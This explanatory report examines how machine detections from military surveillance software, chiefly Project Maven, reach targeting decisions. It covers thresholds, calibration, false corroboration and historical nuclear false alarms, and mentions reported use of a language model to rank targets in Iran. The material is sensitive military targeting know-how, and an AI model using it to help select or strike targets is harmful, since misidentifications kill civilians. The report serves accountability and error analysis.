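# Checking machine detections in military surveillance: error assessment, human validation and audit trails

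## How machine detections reach a military decision

Armed forces use software to find and label vehicles, people, buildings and changes over time in drone video, satellite images, radar and other surveillance data. A machine detection is a single output of that software, marking an object, person or change of a given kind as present at a given place. Militaries adopted this software because their sensors collect far more data than their analysts can review. The detections go onto maps and into intelligence databases and target lists, and some lead to strikes. A wrong detection can therefore lead to deaths, although several people are normally involved between the detection and the use of a weapon.

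Much of the detail is secret. Outsiders learn about it from official demonstrations, interviews, budget papers and press accounts that often rely on unnamed sources. Project Maven, an American programme, is one of the better documented examples.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began as a response to a backlog of unwatched video. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives estimates of 327,000 hours of drone footage for 2011 and roughly 700,000 hours in 2017 for US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. When Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, visited Baghdad in 2016 and asked who was analysing the video from tactical drones, he was told that no one was. In April 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, deputy defense secretary Robert Work set up a team to automate the job (the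 Modern War Institute gives the date as 20 May). That December the team sent its first detector to the Middle East to work on video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Special operations troops who tried the early versions saw promise in them but complained bluntly about the mistakes.

Google initially supplied technology for Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. More than 3,000 had signed a letter against the work, according to *The AI War on Iran*, Democracy Now!'s interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project. Palantir, a data-integration company, took Google's place and built a system broader than a detector. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes the Maven programme, which includes the detectors, from the Maven Smart System, the software platform that takes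 in their output along with many other feeds. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, calls the platform a decision-support system, meaning software that combines data and offers identifications or recommendations that a person can accept or reject.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who said in September 2026 that the system had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. In the remarks Harper quotes, Stanley did not say how many of those targets began as machine detections. The share could be small,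 since the system is also used for planned strikes on sites that intelligence agencies have had on file for years.

A memo of March 2026 ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a formal acquisition programme with steadier funding, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes the memo's promise of rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that a licence of 1 October allows every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, to use the system. In November 2026, Poland signed a five-year contract for it, worth about $300 million according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*.

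Ukraine's forces use Maven and other Palantir software to merge data from thousands of sensors, partly to intercept Russian attack drones, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. Israel used a system called Lavender to target alleged militants in Gaza, according to the opinion outlet Responsible Statecraft.

### From the sensor to the commander

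Suppose a drone films a truck parked beside a shed, and take a single frame of the video.

A surveillance image shows only where someone chose to point the camera, and it leaves out what happened before and after. The image quality may also be poor. Manson told Democracy Now! that the detail separating one object from another can come down to three pixels. The drone's crew know about haze or an awkward angle and could warn people about it, but that information won't accompany the image unless someone writes it down.

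A detector then searches the frame. It is software that developers have trained on many labelled examples to pick out similar patterns in new images. For the truck, it returns a box around some pixels, a label from a fixed list and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score is generally higher when the pixels match the patterns in the training examples more closely. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability that the label is right only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten detections with that score, on images like these, are correct.

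The list of labels also discards information. Manson recounts an early case in which Microsoft, which wrote detectors for Maven, found the finer classes too hard and cut the list to people and vehicles. Practised human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries. A detector that returns only "person" does not distinguish between these, or between a man and a child. Manson adds that this early case does not represent later versions.

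Users can sometimes catch a fault in the detector itself. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. Probasco reports that the corps's soldiers noticed the system's performance slipping as the weather changed and got the developers to improve it. They could do this because they worked alongside the developers, which one user among 100,000 is less likely to do.

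The next filter is the threshold, the confidence score above which the software shows a detection to the user. If the truck scores 0.62, it appears on the screen at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, where the software shows a detection but the object sought is absent, while a higher one produces more misses, where the object is present but the user gets no detection. Whoever sets the threshold makes this trade-off for everyone who later relies on the detections, and an analyst cannot check a detection that the software never displayed. CSIS describes a display that puts a yellow box around each potential target, but it does not mention scores or thresholds, so it is unclear from its account how much of this a Maven user can see or change.

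Then the truck goes onto a map. In 2017 the Maven team used Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that works out an object's coordinates. In the present system, Manson says, the user sees a map of white dots, each with its coordinates, its elevation, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. Combining sources this way can expose a mistake, because a second image or an intercepted signal may contradict the first. It also saves a lot of work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time just getting the data together. But a dot looks more certain than the blurred shape it came from. Two sources that seem to agree may also rely on the same earlier report, and the map symbol may not show this.

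An analyst opens the imagery behind the dot and accepts, corrects or rejects the label. The analyst probably has the best chance of anyone in the chain to catch a bad detection, because they still have the picture and their job is to look at it. In his public demonstration of the system, quoted by DefenseScoop, Stanley made this step sound quick: "left click, right click, left click. Magically, it becomes a detection". The detection then moves into a workflow.

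If the analyst accepts the label, the vehicle's type, coordinates and time of sighting go into an intelligence database, where colleagues elsewhere can use them. Later readers won't know about any doubts the analyst had unless the entry has a place to record them, and they can't challenge the identification without a link to the original frame.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relies on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* to describe the path from database to strike. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail. Planners turn the result into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for the flying units.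 Any of these people could object. But the weaponeer and the lawyer come in after the target has been identified, so their objections are more likely to concern the effects of a strike than whether the database entry describes the target correctly.

The Maven Smart System can compress these stages. According to CSIS, a user can use one interface to select a detected target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch its effects. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. The commander authorises the decision and takes responsibility for it, usually relying on summaries prepared by others.

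How long any of them can look at a detection depends on the pace of decisions. Army leaders told Probasco's team in 2023 and 2024 that they hoped units would one day make a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as chosen. The targeting cell in the exercises had roughly 20 people. If such a cell handled all thousand decisions, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The thousand-an-hour rate was an aspiration, and no one has published a measured figure for Iran. Probasco points out, however, that the older manual process was also slow and left many openings for error.

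### The language model

Press accounts from 2026 describe another piece of software used between the database and the target list, a large language model, which produces text in reply to written requests. The model was Claude, made by Anthropic. According to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), *The Washington Post* cited three people familiar with the system as saying that Maven, with Claude inside it, was helping to prioritise targets in Iran. The Decoder, relaying the same reporting, says the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders generating lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranking those.

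Defense One denies that Claude itself recommends targets and describes it as an interface that helps the other modules work together. The two accounts can both be true, because the *Post*'s claims concern the combined system and it is unclear which component did the ranking. Ranking targets by importance does not check whether they were identified correctly, so a mislabelled shed can still rank high.

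The Pentagon confirmed in October 2026 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the terms of military use. BBC sources cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* said that Claude was still in use the week before, and that it and other language models had helped identify possible targets from material in Maven. During the dispute, the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. CSIS considered it unclear which of the newer suppliers' models, if any, would run inside Maven.

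### Moving objects and known sites

A truck first seen in drone footage has no earlier record. The detector or the analyst may mistake it for something else, or it may drive away or people may gather around it before anyone acts. Manson describes a 2022 case in which American analysts gave Ukraine the position of what they believed was a Russian mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. Such an identification must be correct immediately and is out of date within minutes, so the natural check is another look through the sensor.

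An intelligence agency may keep a record of a fixed site, such as a barracks or radar station, for decades. A map can show both that old record and a new detection as dots. The record of what a building is for can go out of date even when the coordinates are correct and the image is sharp, as apparently happened with the school at Minab in Iran that a US missile hit in 2026. A detector that labels the site "building" is correct, so making it more accurate would not help. It is more useful to ask when someone last checked what the building was for, and on what evidence. Software that compares old and new images might prompt these questions by flagging a new fence or gate, but a person still has to find out what the change means.

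Three remedies address errors in this chain. Error assessment means running the software on data where the right answers are known, to learn how often it is wrong and under what conditions. The resulting error rate cannot show whether a particular truck has been labelled correctly. For that, human validation is needed, in which a person checks an individual output against evidence before anyone uses it. An audit trail is a linked record from which someone else can reconstruct how a sensor reading became a decision. People usually turn to it after a strike has gone wrong, to find out where the error entered and who could have stopped it.

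## What counts as a misidentification, and where it enters

A misidentification happens when someone treats a person, object or place as something it is not. The error may begin in a machine, a record or a human judgment. Missed objects count too, because people then treat occupied ground as empty. The table sorts these errors into six kinds, using the example of the truck parked beside a shed.

| Kind | What went wrong | Evidence that would expose it | Would a better detector help? |
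|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | There is no truck, and the software has put a box around a shadow | A look from another angle or with another kind of sensor | Yes |
| Miss | The truck is there, and the software shows nothing | A search of the raw imagery, or a report from elsewhere | Yes |
| Wrong class | The software labels an ordinary truck "missile launcher" | A sharper image, or a heat or radar reading | Yes, if the image holds enough detail |
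| Wrong location | The label is right, but the coordinates fall on the next farm | Landmarks in the image, or a position from a second sensor | Hardly |
| Wrong status | The army uses trucks of this type, but a farmer is driving this one | Long observation, intercepted messages, people who know the place | No |
| Outdated record | The shed was an army store when an analyst recorded it, and a family lives there now | A recent check of what the building is for | No, though software that spots changes may prompt the check |

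Misses are the hardest of these errors to notice because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look. An object can be misclassified even when the detector works properly. In 1988, for example, the crew of an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

A wrong location usually comes from errors in geometry or from delay. Software works out an object's position from the position of the aircraft, the angle of the camera and the height of the ground. If the angle is wrong by a tenth of a degree, a point 10 kilometres away shifts by about 17 metres, which can move it from one house to the next. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will be 1.7 kilometres from its mapped position after two minutes, even if the original coordinates were exact.

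Wrong status and outdated records can cause a misidentification even when the detector recognises the object correctly. Under the laws of war, an ordinary vehicle or building can become a lawful target through its use, which is often invisible. A truck can look identical in an image whether its tarpaulin covers ammunition or vegetables. Evaluators test a detector by comparing its labels with ground truth, the record of what was really there. If the ground truth for a frame is "truck", the label "truck" counts as correct whoever is driving, so a detector with a perfect score could still contribute to a strike on a farmer.

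The outdated record was even true when someone wrote it, as was apparently the case with the school at Minab.

The farmer's truck, the relabelled shed and the shadow all appear on a map as the same kind of dot. To check whether a dot is wrong, a user has to know what kind of error to look for, because a second photograph would show that the shadow isn't an object but wouldn't show that the truck belongs to a farmer.

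### False alarms in missile warning

Radars and satellites that watch for nuclear attack have produced false alarms since 1960, and the American government has declassified several of its investigations. These systems did not use learned detectors, but their staff had to judge whether an alarm corresponded to anything real, as an analyst must with a dot on a map.

On 5 October 1960, the rising Moon set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. The alarm came from a radar at Thule in Greenland, the first American radar built to detect long-range missiles, which had begun operating days earlier. It swept two fan-shaped beams over the Arctic, one above the other, and a computer estimated the path of any object that crossed them. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study by Ray, reports that NORAD's staff treated the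 alarm as false because the computer had predicted no impact points. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same reason and adds that Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, also treated it as false.

The staff's evidence was therefore a gap in the same system's output, and neither official history mentions a second sensor. The planners wanted at least 15 minutes' warning, but neither history records how much of that time the staff needed. The Moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower beam to the upper one, so waiting for the upper beam would not have helped against a missile that gave the shortest warning time. Among the more dramatic popular versions, *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes signals of a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, a figure that appears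 in neither official history.

The Moon alarm fits two of the six kinds. It was a false alarm in that no missile was there, and a wrong class in that the radar had detected a real object. The Air Force had required the system to reject meteors and atmospheric effects, but Ray's summary of that requirement does not include the Moon. To save money, the Air Force had also opened Thule without the tracking radar that was supposed to reduce false alarms. Each repair dealt only with a cause that had already set off an alarm. Engineers blocked lunar echoes from reaching the computer, but the next false alarms came from electrical interference, partly from vehicles near the antennas, and later ones came from satellites and their fragments.

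On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Defense secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo reproduced in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). A test scenario had got into the live warning display, while the satellites and radars worked normally and showed no launches. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre received some sensor data directly, so their staff noticed the mismatch in less than a minute. By Brown's account, officers judged the attack spurious in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD assessed that no attack was under way.

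*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters still took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Press reports at the time said someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account the Archive calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, wrote that four months of investigation had not reproduced the exact failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

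The 1980 alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), traces the alarm to a faulty circuit in NORAD's message equipment. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff could see nothing wrong when Strategic Air Command telephoned.

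There were again no missiles. Staff at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false because the sensors had detected no launches, the numbers did not follow any sequence that an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD then ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the alarm went off again on 6 June. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* reports that both alerts lasted three minutes.

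The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 looked the same on screen as the one from Thule, but a better detector would not have prevented them, because no detector had made a mistake. One error entered through the software behind the display and the other through the equipment that wrote the messages. To choose a remedy, a reviewer therefore needs to know where an error entered as well as what kind it is. Similarly, a corrupted entry in a target database can look just like a false detection until someone checks it against the sensor data.

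The best-known Soviet case is harder to document. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite system showed one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the glow of missile motors. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. General Yuri Votintsev, a former commander of Soviet missile defence, made the incident public in the 1990s, but Petrov's own later interviews are the only source for his reasoning at the time.

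In those interviews Petrov said that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that the ground radars showed nothing. He recalled deciding within minutes, without being certain. The empty radar screens were weaker evidence than the Americans had in 1979, because ground radars cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon and so would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack.

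Real launches have also caused alarms. On the night of 14 to 15 March 1980, American sensors correctly detected Soviet missiles fired from near the Kuril Islands for training. One missile's possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and officers convened an emergency conference. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reports that they ended it five minutes later, once they knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The sensors had identified the class correctly, but until officers knew the destination, they could not tell whether the launch was an attack. Russia had a similar alarm in 1995 over a research rocket fired off Norway. President Boris Yeltsin said that it had led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The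 radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon made a plainer error of class in October 1979, when it registered an object falling from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) classed the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 as preventable, and NORAD responded by building a separate test facility and changing the format of its line checks. But GAO expected that sensors could again produce false signs of a launch, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

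Missile warning probably makes human checking look more reliable than it usually is. The staff could compare two physical signals, the heat of a missile's motor and the radar echo from its body, and they had good reason to doubt an alarm. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America, and none of the detections was an attack. An analyst hunting for missile launchers in a war expects to find some, and so is less suspicious of the label "launcher". The senators also worried about the opposite error, and asked whether staff who had just dismissed stray data on 3 June could have dealt with a real attack that followed.

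### Why learned detectors go wrong

The engineers at Thule could find the cause of an alarm and write a rule to exclude it. This is harder with a learned detector. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the software labels its training examples correctly. Nobody specifies which image features it should use, so it may rely on features unrelated to the object.

If most launchers in the training images stood on pale desert ground, the software may have learned to use the ground as a clue. It may then miss launchers on snow or in wet forest that it would have found in the desert, and it may label an ordinary truck on pale gravel as a launcher. Changes in weather have a similar effect because they alter contrast and shadows, as soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed with Maven. The confidence score isn't a dependable warning, since the software computes it from the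 same misleading features. Developers can retrain the detector on labelled images from the new area, but they may have few of these at the start of a war.

Some objects cover too few pixels to be identified reliably. In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist, published measurements of how much detail human observers needed to recognise military objects. Converted into pixels across an object's narrow side, his results show that observers needed about 2 to detect that something was there, 8 to tell a truck from a tank and 13 to tell one model from another, with a success rate of about half in each case. A truck 2.5 metres wide covers about 8 pixels in a satellite image where each pixel represents 30 centimetres, but only 2 or 3 where each represents a metre. Software may not match these figures exactly, but when an image lacks the detail that separates two classes, a detector that must choose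 between them can only rely on the surroundings or on which class was more common in training.

Camouflage makes a target resemble its surroundings, while a decoy makes something harmless resemble a target. Learned detectors can respond to patterns that a person would ignore, so a disguise may fool the software but not an analyst, or the reverse. Other kinds of evidence help against both camouflage and decoys. For example, a decoy vehicle may look real in a photograph but give off no engine heat, or stay in place for weeks without leaving tracks.

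The fixed list of labels often has no entry for "something else". For example, a detector with labels only for tanks, trucks and cars might be given a picture of a combine harvester. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each label, then convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. The usual formula, softmax, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the harvester gets raw scores of 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car, the share for "tank" is *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*¹ + *e*⁰), or about 0.94.

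Only the differences between the raw scores affect this result. Scores of −4, −7 and −8 would mean the harvester matched all three labels poorly, yet they also produce 0.94 for "tank". That number means "much more like a tank than like a truck or a car", but the user may read it as "almost certainly a tank". Some detectors score each label separately, so every score can be low, and many have a category for background. Neither feature guarantees the right answer for a harvester if the training images contained none. An "unknown" label helps only if developers test it on kinds of objects absent from the training images, and if analysts are willing to leave an object unidentified.

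### When one error looks like several confirmations

A second source helps to check a doubtful detection only if that source could have contradicted it. False corroboration occurs when several products appear to confirm each other but share a source or a cause of error.

An invented example shows how much it matters whether two sources make their errors independently. Of 100 trucks, 10 are launchers. A detector labels 9 of the 10 launchers correctly but also labels 9 of the 90 ordinary trucks as launchers, so a "launcher" label has a 50 percent chance of being right. Suppose a second source is equally accurate and makes its errors independently. Of the 18 trucks the detector labelled as launchers, the second source will on average give the same label to 8.1 launchers and 0.9 ordinary trucks, so when both sources agree, the chance that the truck is a launcher rises to 90 percent. If the second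 source merely copies the first, it will agree on all 18 trucks, and the analyst will still see two "launcher" reports for each, but the chance stays at 50 percent.

Copying between records can be hard to spot. For example, an analyst accepts a detection and enters it in a database, a colleague cites the entry in an intelligence report, and a language model later summarises both. The summary may then appear to rest on two independent sources, although both came from the same frame of video.

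Sources can also share an error without any copying. Ten frames of the same truck from the same angle will probably produce the same mistake ten times. Two detectors trained on the same mislabelled images may both be wrong about a new photograph. A second opinion from an analyst can also lose its independence if someone first tells the analyst that the object is a launcher. A blind review, in which the analyst labels the image without knowing the first answer, avoids this problem but takes more time.

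The false alarm of June 1980 nearly became a case of false corroboration. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon both received signs of an attack, and both sets came through NORAD's faulty equipment. The circuit inserted 2s at random, so the two displays disagreed, which helped to expose the fault. If it had put the same plausible number into every message, the command posts would have appeared to confirm each other. They would still have had the direct sensor data. After the incident, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare those data with NORAD's messages before alerting the bomber crews.

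Analysts can apply the same test to a target by tracing each report to its original sensor reading and counting readings instead of reports. They also need to check what each reading can establish. A satellite photograph, a drone video and a radar track may be independent and all correctly show a truck, yet contain no evidence about who is driving it.

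## Measuring detection errors

In the simplest kind of test, evaluators cut imagery with known ground truth into square tiles and check whether each tile contains the object sought and whether the detector raised an alarm. Each tile then counts as a true detection, a false alarm, a miss or an empty tile that the detector correctly did not flag.

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = true detections / (true detections + misses)
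- Precision = true detections / (true detections + false alarms)
- False alarm rate = false alarms / all empty tiles
- Base rate = tiles that hold the object / all tiles
- Accuracy = (true detections + empty tiles left alone) / all tiles

A commander worried about launchers nobody has found needs to know recall, while an analyst deciding whether to believe a single detection needs precision. News reports mostly give "accuracy", often without specifying which ratio.

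### An invented example

Suppose an army searches 10,000 tiles for missile launchers, and 100 of the tiles hold one. (The numbers are invented.) The detector has a recall of 90%, so it finds 90 launchers and misses 10. It also raises an alarm on 2% of the 9,900 empty tiles, which adds 198 false alarms. The analysts therefore receive 288 alarms, of which 90 are right, a precision of 31%.

If empty tiles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1, a detector that finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags only 2% of empty tiles will still produce more than two false alarms for every correct one.

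The accuracy of this detector is (90 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.9%. A program that never raised an alarm would score 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 empty tiles, but it would find no launchers. When targets are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how much empty ground the evaluators included in the test.

Precision also depends on the base rate. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

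precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the same detector searches a region where only 10 of 10,000 tiles hold a launcher, it will find 9 and raise about 200 false alarms, so its precision falls to 4%. On a test set where half the tiles hold a launcher, its precision would be 98%. Developers tend to fill their test sets with examples of the object because they need many examples to measure recall. Precision on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in a search of open country.

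### Boxes, areas and frames

Most detectors can draw a box anywhere in an image, so evaluators need a rule for when a box counts as a hit. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Many tests require a score of at least 0.5 and the right label for a hit.

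Small objects fail this rule more easily. A truck 2.5 metres wide and 8 metres long fills a box of about 8 by 27 pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels. If the detector's box is the right size but one pixel off both horizontally and vertically, the two boxes overlap on 182 pixels and together cover 250, which gives 0.73 and counts as a hit. With one-metre pixels, the true box is only about 3 by 8, and the same one-pixel offset leaves an overlap of 14 pixels out of 34, or 0.41. The evaluator then records two errors, a false alarm for the misplaced box and a miss for the truck, although an analyst would see a box on a truck. A looser rule would turn both errors into one hit, so recall figures from two tests are comparable only if the tests used the same rule.

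A detector that can draw boxes anywhere has no fixed number of empty places to leave unmarked, so evaluators cannot calculate a false alarm rate or an accuracy. Instead, they often divide the number of false alarms by the area searched. If each tile in the invented example is 100 metres wide, the 10,000 tiles cover 100 square kilometres, and the 198 false alarms come to about 2 per square kilometre. A headquarters can use this figure to estimate its workload. Searching 5,000 square kilometres of similar ground would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

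*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that Maven's software was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. That is five times the rate in the invented example. At that rate, a strip of front 100 kilometres long and 10 kilometres deep would have 10,000 wrong detections. The review does not give the number of correct detections, so readers cannot calculate precision from it. It also does not specify whether the ten errors involved one class of object or all classes combined.

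With video, a detector's score depends on whether evaluators count frames or objects. In an interview (Hendrix 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*), Manson explains that the first Maven detectors assessed each still frame separately. The boxes flickered on and off, which distracted the analysts. Suppose a truck is in view for ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second, and the software boxes it in 180 of the 300 frames. Recall is 60% if evaluators count frames, but 100% if they count trucks, because the software found the only truck.

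People also make mistakes when preparing the ground truth. Manson told The Wire China that Maven at first relied on volunteers from the armed services to label imagery. Their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers were so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. If the people labeling a test set overlook a launcher, a correct detection of it will count as a false alarm. If the detector overlooks it too, the miss won't appear in the results, and someone would have to search the unflagged imagery to find it.

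### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the army in the invented example raises the threshold, and this lowers the recall to 70% and the false alarm rate to 0.3%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 198 | about 30 |
| Precision | 31% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 99.4% |

False alarms first take up analysts' time. At 72 seconds per alarm, the pace of a 20-person cell that makes a thousand decisions an hour, one person would need almost six hours to review the 288 alarms at the lower threshold and two hours to review the 100 at the higher one. If the analysts fail to catch a false alarm, people living or working at that spot may be killed. At the higher threshold, the software no longer shows 20 of the launchers it showed at the lower one. This endangers anyone within their range, who may be the army's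 own soldiers or the residents of a city under bombardment.

Raising the threshold avoids about 168 false alarms but misses 20 more launchers, or roughly eight false alarms avoided for each additional miss. The higher threshold is therefore better if missing a launcher does less harm than eight false alarms. An engineer can calculate this ratio from test data, but whether the exchange is worth making depends on what the launchers can reach, how many analysts are free to check the alarms and who lives in the area. The commander answers for those judgments, so setting the threshold is a command decision as well as a technical one. If nobody changes the default setting, the developer has in effect made the decision, probably without knowing any of these facts.

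The best trade-off also depends on the base rate, so a threshold that suits one district can be a poor choice in another, even if the detector works equally well in both. In the quieter region with 10 launchers, the higher threshold would avoid about 170 false alarms but miss only 2 more launchers, or about 85 fewer false alarms for each extra miss.

American planners seem to vary their tolerance for error with the place. People in the military told Manson that an algorithmic war at sea, where a stray weapon hits water, differed from one in a city, where it hits civilians. According to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reasoning is that once commercial ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, planners could treat everything in it as hostile and use software that registers a vessel without identifying it. This assumes that the base rate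 of enemy ships has become so high that false alarms hardly matter. The argument fails for a fishing boat whose crew never heard the warning. The detector would correctly register a vessel, but planners would wrongly treat it as hostile.

Commentators disagree about who is responsible for such settings. According to a writer for Inside Story, Manson argues that pointing to policy on acceptable targets and civilian casualties shifts responsibility away from the designers and users of AI. The writer replies that policy cannot be separated from the responsibility of designers and users, since their choices produce the settings. The launcher example supports the writer's view, at least for thresholds, because the developers determine which combinations of misses and false alarms are available and someone in the chain of command picks one.

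The right threshold also depends on what the detection is for. *Point, click, destroy* recounts a case in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the Maven team ran the software on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. One test on one video can't establish the error rate, but it illustrates a use for which a low threshold makes sense. When the software is used to warn of bystanders, a false alarm delays a strike, while a miss may kill someone. But a false alarm may itself kill someone if the software is used to suggest targets, so a single threshold for the label "person" is unlikely to suit both purposes.

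### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if, among detections with the same confidence score, the share that are correct equals that score. To check this, evaluators group detections by score and count how many in each group are correct. The table gives invented results for the launcher detector in two areas.

| Confidence score | Correct in the test area, where 1 tile in 100 holds a launcher | Correct in an area where 1 tile in 1,000 does |
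|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 47% |

In the test area the detector is perfectly calibrated, so there are nine correct detections with a score of 0.9 for every wrong one. The last column assumes that launchers are ten times rarer but that the detector responds to launchers and to empty ground exactly as before. With a tenth as many launchers and almost the same amount of empty ground, there is 0.9 of a correct detection for every wrong one, so 47% (0.9 / 1.9) of detections with that score are correct. A user who had learned to trust a score of 0.9 would see the same score but would now be wrong more often than right.

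Evaluators often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error. They take the gap between the score and the share correct in each group, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of detections in its group. If the three groups here are equally large, the error is zero in the test area and 45 percentage points in the second area.

Scores also become less reliable when the images no longer resemble the training examples. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles. The program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program was now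 right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90 percent confident. He blamed the training data.

A 65-point gap is larger than any in the invented table. But the evidence is a general's spoken summary, which doesn't include the number of images or a definition of "right", and the program was still experimental. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", which makes the test sound more like combat use than the original article does.

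Developers can recalibrate a detector for a new area by checking detections from that area and replacing each score with the share of detections at that score that were correct. In the second area of the table, a score of 0.9 would then appear to the user as 0.47. This corrects the scores but doesn't improve the detector, since the detections stay in the same order and a launcher that scored below an ordinary truck still does. It also requires new ground truth, which is often hard to get. According to the Defense One article, pictures of pedestrians are much easier to collect than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Researchers partly make up for the shortage with artificial images, but a detector's scores on those may not carry over to real ones.

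### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2017 trial in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, the software was correctly identifying people, cars and types of building in ScanEagle video about 60 percent of the time. Just over a week in, the rate was about 80 percent. The earliest report of these figures appears to be Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), a Defense One article from that December.

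Between the two results, the team had updated the software six times in about eight days. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, explained that the location had more scrub, fewer buildings or different animals than the training videos, so the first days of any deployment were important for refining the algorithm. The 80% therefore describes a detector that had just been adjusted to one location. The article does not describe the test, but if the team measured the 80% on the same footage it had used for the adjustments, the figure would be too high for new footage. Trajectory Magazine later repeated the 80% but left out the 60% and the six updates.

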